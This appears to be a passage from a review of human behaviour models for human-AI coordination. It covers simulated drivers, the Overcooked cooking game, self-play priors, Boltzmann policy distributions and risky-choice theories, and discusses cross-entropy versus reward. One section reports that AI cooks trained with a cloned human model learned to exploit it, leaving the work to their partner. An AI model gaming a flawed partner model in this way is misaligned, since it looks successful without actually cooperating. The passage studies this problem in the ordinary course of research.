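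With the myopic driver, the mistake did affect the robot's performance. With about 250 samples, the theory-of-mind robot had learned to change lanes and pass the other car, while the black-box robot was still hitting it. By 2,500 samples, the black-box robot had learned that it could push this driver out of the lane, while the theory-of-mind robot was still changing lanes and doing no better than before.

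More data did not help the theory-of-mind learner because it can only adjust its five weights, and no choice of weights makes a modelled driver who plans five steps ahead act like one who plans a single step. The Beta(8,2) prior described earlier is different because it loses influence as observations accumulate, even if it is mistaken. With the panicking driver, the theory-of-mind learner could only scrape past the stopped car, while the black-box robot changed lanes and passed at full speed.

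Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether the models would transfer to new people. They trained both learners on the original driver and tested them with each altered one, without retraining. Both did worse than with the original driver, but the theory-of-mind learner did better than the black-box learner every time, even with the panicking driver. Its assumptions were badly wrong for that driver, but they did less harm than the patterns the network had learned from the original driver. A developer who has no data on the new people may therefore prefer the structured model, even if a black-box model would do better with that data.

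### Accurate predictions and useful predictions

These experiments score a human model by the reward the robot earns using it, not by the accuracy of its predictions. In principle, a wrong prediction could raise the reward by offsetting a weakness in the robot's planner. Suppose the robot plans five steps ahead and the human would make room on the seventh step. With an accurate model, the robot has no reason to start the manoeuvre, because the benefit lies beyond its horizon. If the model wrongly predicts room on the fourth step, the robot may start the manoeuvre and end up better off. With a longer horizon, the same wrong prediction could cause a collision.

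In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in two tasks, motorway driving and handing over an object. They built eight models of drivers, most fitted to recordings from German motorways, and six of people handing over an object. They scored each model on standard measures of similarity to the human recordings. Then they trained a robot policy with each model as its partner and tested every policy with a separate set of simulated humans, fitted to recordings held back for this test.

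No measure of similarity reliably identified the best training partner. One measure was the average KL divergence between the model and real people on features such as speed and acceleration. In driving, the model with the lowest divergence was the best training partner of the eight, or tied for best after rounding. In the handover task, the model with the lowest divergence was the worst of the six, although its movements also looked among the most human. A second measure, the Fréchet distance, was lowest for the worst handover model in every version of the test.

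The driving result is also odd because the winning model, a simple cloned neural network, crashed in 63% of its simulated runs and left the road in 75%. Two traditional rule-based models never crashed but scored worse, with KL divergences of about 0.23 and 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the network. Even a model that accelerated and steered at random scored 0.05, despite crashing in 91% of runs. A model can match how often people drive at each speed without matching when they do so, and an average over features doesn't show the difference.

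Jiang and colleagues suggest that a partner who drives badly gives the robot useful practice with difficult situations, though policies trained with random drivers did poorly. The test also favours robots that can cope with reckless partners, because five of the eight simulated drivers used for testing were neural networks or random drivers of the same types. One comparison avoids this problem because the test partner was the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based model that almost never crashes. The policy trained with that same model earned 26.9, less than the policies trained with each of the five other non-random models. The correct model of the test partner was therefore not the best partner to train with.

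This study didn't test the robots with people, so it can't show which human model would produce the best robot for real use. It does show that a developer who wants a training partner should measure the results of training directly. The findings don't apply to an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions, because errors in its human model directly affect the goal it infers.

### Starting from optimal play

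The theory-of-mind learner's advantage came from assumptions that it could not later drop. Yang and colleagues wanted a prior that would help when data are scarce and have little influence when they are plentiful. They assumed only that people's behaviour is closer to optimal than to random, and built this assumption into the starting point of a neural network.

Yang and colleagues first trained a program to play the cooking game by self-play, with a new sample of kitchens in each round. It trained on about 1.5 million of the 10^13 possible kitchens, over some 600 million time steps. They then copied its weights into a second network, which became the human model. Finally, they fine-tuned this network by behaviour cloning on recorded games, and stopped when its error on held-out games began to rise. In a variant, they froze every layer except the last, so the human data could change only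 about 400 parameters. This variant assumes that people and optimal players represent the kitchen in the same way and differ only in how they act on that representation.

The recordings came from a simulated cook. At every time step, it picks the most convenient next task, such as fetching an onion, and plans a route. It then takes the first step half the time and waits the other half. Yang and colleagues set the waiting rate to match recordings of real players. Two copies of this cook played one game in each of 40 kitchens. According to the main text, half of this data was for training and half for testing, but according to the appendix, all 32,000 decisions were training data.

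Yang and colleagues paired every human model with a copy of itself in each of the five test kitchens, which ranged from very easy to very hard, and counted the reward. The model cloned from random starting weights earned nothing in any kitchen. The self-play program, which had seen no human data, earned far more than the simulated cook. The models that started from self-play and then learned from the recordings came much closer to the cook's reward. Freezing the early layers helped somewhat in the harder kitchens.

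The result was zero partly because the network had to learn from raw data. Earlier human models for this game received 66 features that researchers had chosen by hand. Yang and colleagues gave their networks the full state of the kitchen as 910 numbers, because no short list of features would suit every layout. Hand-picked features are also prior knowledge, so the experiment compares one kind of prior knowledge with almost none.

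Yang and colleagues then trained AI cooks to work with each human model and tested them with the simulated cook. The AI cooks did best in almost every kitchen when the human model they trained with had started from self-play, although some margins were slim. The model cloned from scratch was poor enough that AI cooks trained with it did worse than the self-play program, which used no human model and assumed its partner was optimal. But the self-play program often forced its partner to change course, while the better AI cooks kept out of the way.

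### Why reward and cross-entropy disagree

On reward, then, the optimal start made the difference between complete failure and reasonable play. Cross-entropy gives a different picture.

| Starting point of the human model | Cross-entropy in training | Cross-entropy in the test kitchens | Reward in the test kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.34 | 1.60 | Zero |
| Self-play weights | 1.09 | 1.70 | Much closer to the simulated cook's |
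| Self-play weights, all but the last layer frozen | 1.23 | 1.61 | Much closer, and higher in the harder kitchens |

The unfrozen model with the optimal start predicted behaviour in new kitchens slightly less well than the model trained from scratch, even though it had fitted the training games more closely.

Much of the disagreement comes from waiting, which takes up roughly 55% of real players' time steps and about half of the simulated cook's. Consider two imaginary models of a cook who waits exactly half the time. One gives waiting a probability of 50% and each of the other five actions 10%, whatever the situation. The other also gives waiting 50%, but puts 40% on the move it expects and 2.5% on each of the remaining four. Suppose that when the cook does move, the second model's expected move is right half the time. Its average score on moves is then

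½ × −ln(0.4) + ½ × −ln(0.025) = 2.30

which is exactly the first model's score, −ln(0.1). Both have an overall cross-entropy of 1.50. Yet the first model knows nothing about cooking and would wander around the kitchen at random, while the second often heads for the right place.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated the waiting decisions from the rest. The model cloned from scratch gave waiting such a high probability that it predicted those decisions better than the simulated cook's own rules did. This made up for its poor predictions of the other decisions. The models with the optimal start gave waiting a more realistic probability.

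If Yang and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, all three models in the table did worse in the test kitchens than the example's imaginary model, which knows only the waiting rate. A cook who waits half the time and otherwise makes one predictable move has a noise ceiling of about 0.69, so all three were far from predicting the cook's moves well.

The two measures also rank models of real players differently. Before choosing their simulated cook, Yang and colleagues fitted three versions to recordings of people. The version that best matched people's reward waited on only 4% of steps and had a cross-entropy of 3.19. The version they chose, which waits on half of steps, had a cross-entropy of 1.62 but earned a less human-like reward. People spend many steps waiting and still deliver soup, and none of the three versions reproduced both behaviours.

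Laidlaw and colleagues encountered the same conflict in Minecraft, where they recorded 18 building sessions by five people. They compared cloning, planning, and a method called piKL that combines the two. piKL searches through sequences of actions and favours those that both build the house and are given a high probability by the cloned model.

| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
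|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning only | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Cloning with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 80% | 95% |

The cloned model predicted single actions best but built far too slowly, probably because its small errors compounded. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the pace close to that of people. When Laidlaw and colleagues gave the cloned model more weight in the search, the cross-entropy improved but the building slowed. Less weight did the opposite, so no setting was best on both measures. The combined models also tended to produce the assistants that did best in tests with other human models.

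Reward is not a safe replacement for cross-entropy, because it reduces a game to one number, and two cooks can deliver the same number of soups by different routes. Yang and colleagues note that a model could match people's reward perfectly by memorising the recordings. A developer who reports both measures will at least notice when a model has learned only the most common action or only how to win.

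### How much data the optimal start saves

Yang and colleagues conclude that their prior makes human models "vastly" more data-efficient. To support this, one would want a learning curve for each starting point, showing how many recorded games a model starting from random weights needs to match one that starts from self-play and is given 40 games. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain a learning curve, because every comparison in multiple kitchens uses the same dataset.

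To match the reward of the model that started from self-play, a model starting from random weights needs more data than this dataset contains. The result doesn't show whether it needs twice as much or a thousand times as much. On cross-entropy, the experiment found no saving in data from starting with self-play.

The saving on reward could also have a simple explanation. The self-play program can already deliver soup before it sees any human data, and it differs from the simulated cook mainly in that it never waits. Yang and colleagues observe that people and self-play programs hardly differ in strategy in this game, and that people are mainly slower. Making the self-play program wait half the time might therefore produce a fairly human-like reward with no cloning. Estimating the waiting rate to within ten percentage points takes only about 100 decisions. The paper does not include this comparison,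 so it isn't clear how much the program learned from fine-tuning beyond the waiting rate.

The choice of simulated cook also favours the method. It plans its route without error and falls short of optimal play largely by waiting, so the assumption that humans are closer to optimal than to random is true by construction. Yang and colleagues reply that their cook earns far less than an optimal player, and that two noisier versions gave similar results in preliminary tests. The noisier versions are the better defence, because a low reward that comes mostly from waiting is weak evidence of how the cook chooses its moves.

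How close real people come to optimal play depends on the task. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), 200 online workers each played 15 navigation games on a grid. Assuming that they always moved optimally predicted 71% of moves by workers in the test group, while a model trained on about 70,000 decisions by other workers predicted 84%. The assumption needed no human data and was only 13 percentage points less accurate. But finding a way across a grid is easy, and people would presumably be further from optimal in a harder task.

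Training on data from the test environment can matter more than the choice of starting weights. Yang and colleagues also trained models on 16,000 time steps from each test kitchen. Cross-entropy there fell to 1.10 with random starting weights and 1.12 with self-play weights, compared with 1.60 and 1.70 for the models trained on other kitchens. Yang and colleagues note that some of this improvement may come from memorising the kitchen. The improvement again did not carry over to reward. AI cooks whose human models had learned from many kitchens usually earned as much reward as those whose human models had learned from the test kitchen, and sometimes more.

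### Follow-up work

No later study seems to have repeated the full method with recordings of real people. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) tests AI cooks in five new kitchens, reusing Yang and colleagues' simulated cook as a stand-in for people. Its scores therefore depend on how well the simulated cook represents people, which needs checking.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) repeated the self-play step and tested the result with people. They trained a program across a space of about 10^17 kitchens, then recruited 80 people to play with it and with several rival programs. Each person played in one of two kitchens that the program had not been trained in. It scored higher than a rival trained in those kitchens with a varied population of partners, but lower than the best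 existing method, which had also been trained there. Players still rated it a better partner than the rivals, and it bumped into them less often. In simulated tests on 100 new kitchens, the rivals trained in a single kitchen scored zero.

This supports part of the reasoning behind the optimal start. A program that practises in many kitchens learns things about the task that remain useful with real people in a new kitchen. But Jha and colleagues did not train a model to predict people, and a program can be a good partner by keeping out of the way, without knowing what the other player will do next. Their study therefore can't show how much human data such practice saves.

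*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses real recordings, but in the opposite order. It first clones a policy from 10 minutes to 30 hours of driving logs, then uses that policy to keep self-play close to human behaviour.

### What simulated humans leave out

Choudhury and colleagues warn that real drivers may depart from the theory in different ways than the altered simulated drivers do. Researchers can only include errors they have thought of, and each altered driver has one or two. Real drivers may plan only a short way ahead, have blind spots and occasionally panic, and the combination could matter more than any one of these errors.

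In both main experiments, all the training data also came, in effect, from a single person, so the models did not have to learn how people vary. The 500 or 900 samples at which the black-box model overtook its rival cannot be converted into hours of driving by a mixed group of people. With real drivers, it could overtake much later, because their behaviour is noisier, or earlier, because the theory fits them less well.

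People also change as they interact. A player who notices that an AI cook always takes the left-hand pot will start using the right-hand one. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out such adaptation to isolate the effect of the starting point. The simulated driver responds to the robot's plan, but by a rule that doesn't change with experience. A model that does well with either simulation could still fail with people who learn.

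Simulations are better at showing why a method works or fails than how often it will. They show that a wrong assumption does no harm until the task depends on it, and that a network can learn to predict waiting while learning almost nothing about cooking. But the choice between a structured model and a black box depends on how far people depart from the structured model's assumptions. A developer can learn only from recordings of real drivers whether those drivers are more like the simulated driver with blind spots or the one who panics.

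## Recorded human play in cooperative games

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the cooking game in which Yang and colleagues tested their simulated cook. The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, and they recorded pairs of people playing it. Other researchers have since used the recordings to test how well a model can predict human players without training on their play. Some have also asked whether an AI player needs a model of humans at all.

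Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 time steps and put it in a dish. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, use whatever is in front of them, or stay still. The five kitchens make cooperation difficult in different ways. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel around a central counter without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed to do a different job. In Counter Circuit, pairs do better if they pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

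### The recordings and the cloned models

Pairs of online workers played games of about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. Carroll and colleagues discarded unfinished games and games with scores that one person could roughly have reached alone. The remaining 76 games, 12 to 17 for each kitchen, contain just under four hours of play and about 180,000 decisions. Because the weakest pairs are missing, a model trained on these games may predict beginners poorly.

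For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues split the games into two halves and trained a cloned model on each half. One model was the practice partner for an AI cook, and the other, the proxy, stood in for people when they tested that cook. Each model learned from six to eight games, or roughly 12,000 to 17,000 decisions. Because they had so little data, the researchers gave the models the hand-picked features mentioned earlier, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. They also programmed each model to act at random after three steps in the same position, because two copies would sometimes walk into each other indefinitely.

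When playing with copies of themselves, most of the cloned models scored about as well as an average person in three of the kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Carroll and colleagues trained on only one amount of data per kitchen, so it isn't clear whether more games would have raised the scores in those two kitchens to the human average.

### How an AI cook exploits a poor human model

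Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues explain with a small example why it works less well for cooperation. Suppose a program expects perfect play from the other player. In a competitive game, it chooses a move that guarantees 3 points, and when the opponent makes a mistake it gets 7. In a cooperative game, it chooses a move worth 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, and when the partner makes a mistake the team gets 1. The false assumption does harm only in the cooperative game. In Coordination Ring, for example, cooks trained by self-play usually expected everyone to walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

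Training with a cloned model adapts the AI cook to more realistic partner behaviour, but it also rewards the cook for exploiting that particular model. In most kitchens, AI cooks that trained with a competent cloned model from the start never learned to play well and relied on the model to earn points. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the partner with the cloned model. Even then, the AI cook left most of the hard work to its partner when it played from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages.

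A planning program treated the cloned model's most likely action as certain and worked out a near-optimal plan around it. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner. When it planned with one cloned model and played with the other, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The loops lasted because neither program ever acted at random. Both clones came from recordings of the same kitchen, so modest prediction errors were enough to ruin the plan.

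Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, who each played in all five kitchens with one of three AI cooks. In three kitchens, the cook trained with a cloned model scored higher than both cooks trained without human data, and in the other two it scored about as high as the better of them. Carroll and colleagues excluded games in which people deliberately got in the AI's way. With those games included, its advantage over the cook trained by self-play falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). A few games per kitchen were therefore enough to make a somewhat better partner, even though the cloned models were crude.

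### A probability for every policy

Cloning requires new recordings for every kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan wanted to predict people in a kitchen with no recordings, using only the goal of the game and what the person had done so far. Boltzmann rationality ignores the second kind of information, as the commuter example showed. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that a person has a consistent way of acting, and that ways of acting that earn more reward are more likely. Their Boltzmann policy distribution applies the exponential to whole policies:

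P(policy) ∝ exp(β × J(policy))

Here J is the total reward the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less.

The example of the commuter with routes worth 4, 5 and 1 illustrates the difference. Suppose β is 1 and there are only three possible policies, each of which assigns an 80% probability to one route and 10% to each of the others. The policy that assigns 80% to A is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.8.

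| Policy | Average value | Exponential | Probability at first | Probability after one A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 3.8 | 44.7 | 32% | 79% |
| Favours B | 4.5 | 90.0 | 64% | 20% |
| Favours C | 1.7 | 5.5 | 4% | 1% |

At first, the probability that the commuter takes A is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68, or about 32%. After the commuter takes A once, the first policy becomes much more likely by Bayes' rule, and the probability of A the next day rises to 65%. After four days of A it is 80%, the highest these policies allow, while Boltzmann rationality still gives A 27%. If the commuter instead takes B on the second day, the probability of A returns to about 33%.

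### From three policies to a kitchen

A human player could follow any of infinitely many policies, so the model needs a starting distribution over all of them before it takes reward into account. Laidlaw and Dragan call this the base measure. In each situation, it draws the probabilities of the six actions from a Dirichlet distribution. A single number, α, sets how consistent the model assumes people are. With six actions, the prior carries as much weight as 1.2 observations if α is 0.2, and six if α is 1. Leaving reward aside, seeing a person take an action once raises the predicted probability that they will repeat it in the same situation from 17% to 55% if α is 0.2, but only to 29% if α is 1. Laidlaw and Dragan used 0.2, which predicted real players better than 1 in all three kitchens they tested.

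Nobody can calculate the resulting distribution exactly, so they approximate it in four steps:

1. A neural network receives the current situation and a latent vector, which is a list of 1,000 random numbers, and outputs a probability for each action. Each latent vector produces a different policy.
2. Reinforcement learning increases the average reward of these policies. On its own, this would make every latent vector produce much the same near-optimal policy.
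3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these policies from policies drawn from the base measure. Its average score estimates the KL divergence between the two groups. Training subtracts this score from the reward, which keeps the policies varied.
4. Laidlaw and Dragan sample 50,000 policies, let each play one episode, and train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict every action from the situation and the actions before it.

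None of the 50,000 policies belongs to a real person. To predict them well, the transformer has to learn to infer a policy's later actions from its early ones, as in the commuter example. Laidlaw and Dragan also tried estimating the person's latent vector directly, but this was slower and predicted people less well.

They first tested the distribution on a simulated person who repeatedly walks around an obstacle to pick apples. After a few steps, the model predicted which way the person would go around next time. It predicted better than Boltzmann rationality even for simulated people who chose a side at random on each trip, because it learned that they never turned back halfway.

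### The test on real players

Laidlaw and Dragan then predicted people's actions in Carroll and colleagues' recordings of Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Measured by cross-entropy, a self-play program and a Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other people's play in the same kitchen, although the only human data it had seen was less than three minutes of the current player's actions.

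This result looks stronger than it is because players often stayed still. Laidlaw and Dragan also tested a version of their model that kept the base measure but ignored the goal of the game. It too rivalled the cloned model, mainly by predicting that the cook would stay still. When they excluded decisions to stay still, this version predicted poorly. Boltzmann rationality improved but still did worse than both the Boltzmann policy distribution and the cloned model. These figures are better evidence for the method because they show that knowing the goal helps to predict where people move. On the same decisions, the Boltzmann policy distribution picked the right action slightly less often than the cloned model.

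The saving in data is also smaller than the paper suggests. It describes cloning as needing "vast amounts of human data", but the cloned model learned from only about half of the games for each kitchen, or 18 to 24 minutes of play by pairs. The cloned model also had no access to the player's earlier actions. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* found in its navigation games that such a history makes cloned models more accurate, so the cloned model's lead might have been larger with it.

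The method requires knowing the reward function, which is obvious in a game about delivering soup but often unclear elsewhere. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest inferring an unknown reward function from behaviour in other environments, provided that it has a simple form. A very flexible reward function would need as much data as cloning. The method also assumes that people act near-optimally, and this has to be roughly correct. The method replaces human data with computing time, since the model has to be recomputed for each kitchen, which took some 50 million simulated time steps.

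AI cooks that had practised with policies from the new distribution scored higher than cooks that had practised with a Boltzmann-rational partner, and nearly as high as cooks that had practised with a cloned model. However, Laidlaw and Dragan tested all of them with a cloned model standing in for people. Giving the AI cook a memory of its partner's actions made little difference, although the new distribution's main advantage for prediction is that it can learn from such actions.

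### When people are close to optimal

In the single-player navigation game described earlier, the assumption that people always moved optimally predicted 71% of their moves, nearly as many as a trained model did. The same study includes a two-player game on a larger grid, where 190 people played 30 rounds each with an AI partner. In that game, the assumption predicted only 45% of moves, while a model trained on about 136,000 decisions predicted 79%.

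The games differ in ways that explain much of this drop. In the single-player game, people can only move, and only fixed obstacles get in their way. In the two-player game, they can also stay still, and the pair earns nothing if they collide, so it can be sensible to pause and see where the other player is going. The "optimal" model always takes the shortest path to its goal, so it is wrong whenever someone pauses or steps aside. Some of its errors may therefore come from a poor definition of optimal play. People also made real mistakes. Although the researchers told them which goal to reach, they and their partners reached matching goals in only 55% of games, and collided in about 16%.

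People often wait in Overcooked. The game also has several equally good ways to play. Walking clockwise around a counter may be as fast as walking anticlockwise, so a self-play program that has learned only one direction will mispredict half of the people, even if they all play perfectly.

The choice of score matters as well. The navigation study counts how often the model's first choice is right, while cross-entropy also penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a model's first choice out of four moves is right 71% of the time, but the model always gives that move a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its cross-entropy is

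0.71 × −ln(0.97) + 0.29 × −ln(0.01) = 1.36

which is barely better than the 1.39 of a random guess. If the model instead gave its first choice 71%, it would score 0.92. An optimal policy can thus be a useful guide to people's moves and still look worthless on cross-entropy, until someone estimates how often people depart from it. That estimate takes far less data than cloning.

Knowing a person's goal also helps predict their actions. In a later round of the two-player game, people chose their own goals. The cloned model predicted 61% of their actions when the researchers gave it a random goal, and 73% when they gave it a goal inferred from the players' moves. This improvement required no further training data, but it did rely on the assumption that people's moves reveal their goals.

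### Short programs as human models

People do many things by routine, without working out the best action each time. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore models a person as a short computer program, such as "walk left until you reach a wall, then turn back". Its method, ROTE, gives a language model a record of someone's actions, typically about 20 steps, and asks it for many Python programs that could have produced them. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and splits ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each wrong prediction divides a program's weight by 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly, so two wrong predictions divide it by about 2,000. The final prediction combines the programs with the most weight.

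In a test of ROTE on human behaviour, ten participants acted out ten routines in a grid world, such as patrolling the walls or carrying blocks to a corner. Another 25 people saw the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted about as accurately as these people did. It did better than them on repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, and worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. It also beat a cloned model, but that model had trained on 900 recordings of scripted agents rather than people, so the comparison doesn't show how many human recordings ROTE can replace.

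A program can also carry over to a new environment, because a rule like "walk until you reach a wall" works in any room. The researchers had ROTE observe an agent for 20 steps in one grid and then predict its next ten actions in another, without updating the programs. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than those of the alternatives. However, all the agents in this test were scripted to follow the kind of rule that ROTE searches for. The human participants had also been asked to follow routines, yet ROTE predicted them better with more flexible programs than with strict sets of rules. People who choose their own goals might be considerably harder to predict in a new room.

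### Partners trained without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A cloned partner behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so the AI cook encounters more varied situations in training, and this variety might help even if the clone is nothing like a person. They thought this unlikely because an AI cook trained with a population of other programs had done no better than one trained by self-play. But that population had only three members, all trained to play well together.

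*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses a much more varied population. In its method, fictitious co-play, 32 programs first learn the cooking game separately by self-play. The researchers save each program before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end, which gives 96 partners with different habits and skill levels. A new AI cook then practises with all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new cook has to adapt to them.

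In a test with 114 people, this cook delivered more soups than one trained with a cloned human model, and people preferred it as a partner. Training without the saved early versions, which served as unskilled partners, cut deliveries with a cloned stand-in for people from 10.6 to 4.7 soups per game. Real players rarely move, and a cook that has practised only with experts has never dealt with a partner who stands in the way.

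Strouse and colleagues trained the cloned model in this comparison on half of the five games they recorded per kitchen. That gave it about 6,000 decisions, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues usually had. The result shows that varied practice partners can be more useful than that amount of human data, but not how much more useful. The method with varied partners also used some human data, because the researchers chose which programs to try with people partly by testing them with a model cloned from the other half of the games.

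The two-player navigation study used far more data. Its researchers trained one AI partner with a model cloned from the 136,000 decisions and another by fictitious co-play, then tested these and three others with 400 people. In simulation, the first scored 0.63 and the second 0.58, but the simulation favoured the first because its partner was the same cloned model that AI had trained with. With real people, the two did not differ significantly. The best partner for real people combined the cloned model with an assumption that people infer the AI's goal from its movements and respond to it. Human data therefore helped in this game, but only when combined with a better account of how people think.

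Training in varied kitchens can also substitute for training with varied partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested training one cook for arbitrary kitchens so that it would have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues later trained the self-play cook described earlier this way, and people rated it highly in kitchens it had never practised in. They explain the benefit with a game in which two players must each reach a different green square. If the squares never move, self-play programs settle on a convention, such as red goes up and blue goes down, and fail with a partner who has learned the opposite one. If the squares move every time, the programs can't rely on such a convention and have to respond to each other. Further practice in a single kitchen made the cook better there with unfamiliar partners, but worse in new kitchens.

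Other researchers have tried to vary the training partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to adopt different conventions. In tests with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the resulting AI cook scored higher than an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposes the AI to a range of suboptimal partners. This also helped when the AI played with 40 people, although teams with a person generally scored lower than teams of two programs. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also varies the partners' style and skill, while *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extends the tests with people to teams of three. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies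 both the partners and the kitchens, and had 73 people play with six kinds of AI cook.

Most of these tests with people use the five kitchens from 2019. They are good evidence that an AI can work with unfamiliar people without training on human data, but weaker evidence that it can do so in an unfamiliar environment.

All of these methods also assume that the developer knows what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows this assumption failing in a version of the game where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. When the human player uses only tomatoes, a cook trained by fictitious co-play keeps adding onions, and the mixed soups are worth nothing. Its training partners covered every level of skill, but none disliked onions. The paper proposes training with partners who have such preferences, which requires the developer to guess which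 preferences people might have.

An AI partner trained by fictitious co-play cannot replace a model of human behaviour for inferring goals or simulating experiments, because the method produces a policy for the AI and does not estimate the probability of each action a person might take.

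## Laboratory choices between gambles

The main studies of cooperative play trained each human model on a single amount of data, so they have no learning curves. Learning curves are much easier to get for choices between gambles, which economists and psychologists call risky choice. A typical problem offers $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. A few numbers define each problem, so researchers can generate thousands of them, and participants need only seconds to answer each one. When many people answer the same problem, the share who choose an option approximates the probability that a human model should output. Participants usually see the payoffs and probabilities, so researchers have to guess less about what people believe their choices will lead to.

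Each problem is a small environment, and the model has to predict choices in problems it was not trained on. These problems are new instances of a familiar task, which is the mildest of the three kinds of novelty described earlier.

### Expected utility and prospect theory

The simplest theory is that people maximise expected value, the average payoff over many plays. An 80% chance of $4 is worth $3.20 on average, so they should prefer it to $3. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff x with a utility u(x), and values a gamble at

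sum over all outcomes of p × u(x)

where p is the outcome's probability. If each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, a person may reasonably take the certain $3. The Boltzmann formula can then turn the two gambles' values into choice probabilities.

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published choices that no utility function can explain. Only 20% of their participants preferred an 80% chance of 4,000 to a certain 3,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, someone who takes the certain 3,000 must have u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so that person should also prefer the chance of 3,000 in the second problem, but many participants who took the certain 3,000 chose the chance of 4,000 there.

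Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory changes both parts of the calculation. A value function replaces utility:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β for losses

The exponents α and β are usually below 1, so the second $100 matters less than the first. The number λ measures loss aversion, and Tversky and Kahneman later estimated it at about 2.25, which means that a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain. A weighting function replaces the probabilities:

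w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.61, their estimate for gains, a 1% chance counts as 5.5%, a 20% chance as 26%, a 25% chance as 29%, an 80% chance as only 61%, and certainty as 100%. Taking α = 0.88 and measuring payoffs in thousands, the certain 3 is worth 2.63 and the 80% chance of 4 is worth 2.06. In the second problem, the 25% chance of 3 is worth 0.76 and the 20% chance of 4 is worth 0.88, so the theory predicts the reversal.

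Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory around four such anomalies. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2016) lists 14, some of which point in opposite directions. For example, people often overvalue rare events when they only read a description of the gamble, but undervalue them once they see how their choices turn out. When Erev and colleagues offered a choice between a sure gain of 1 and a 5% chance of 20, which have the same expected value, 39% of choices favoured the gamble before feedback and 33% afterwards. When the same amounts were losses, 63% of choices after feedback favoured the gamble. The classic effects also tended to be smaller than in the original experiments. The 20% and 65% reported above became 42% and 61% when students played for small sums of real money.

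### BEAST and its four sampling tendencies

Erev and colleagues proposed a single model for all 14 anomalies. BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, has no value or weighting function. A simulated person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

(expected value of A − expected value of B) + (average simulated payoff of A − average simulated payoff of B) + noise > 0

The simulated payoffs come from a few imagined plays of both gambles, at most three in the fitted model. Four sampling tendencies determine what the person imagines:

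- Unbiased sampling draws outcomes with their true probabilities, or from remembered outcomes once there is feedback. It favours the option that would more often have turned out better, and so reduces the chance of immediate regret.
- Equal weighting treats every possible outcome as equally likely.
- Pessimism assumes the worst outcome of each gamble. It applies only if a gain is possible and the worst outcomes of the two gambles are clearly different. Otherwise it works like equal weighting.
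- Sensitivity to sign considers only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and treats all gains as equally large.

The table applies these tendencies to the two problems, with payoffs of 3 and 4, that expected utility theory could not explain. Each figure is the average simulated payoff of the gamble on 4 minus that of the gamble on 3.

| | 80% chance of 4, against 3 for certain | 20% chance of 4, against 25% chance of 3 |
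|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected value | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| Unbiased sampling | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| Equal weighting | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Pessimism | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| Sensitivity to sign | −0.8 | −0.2 |

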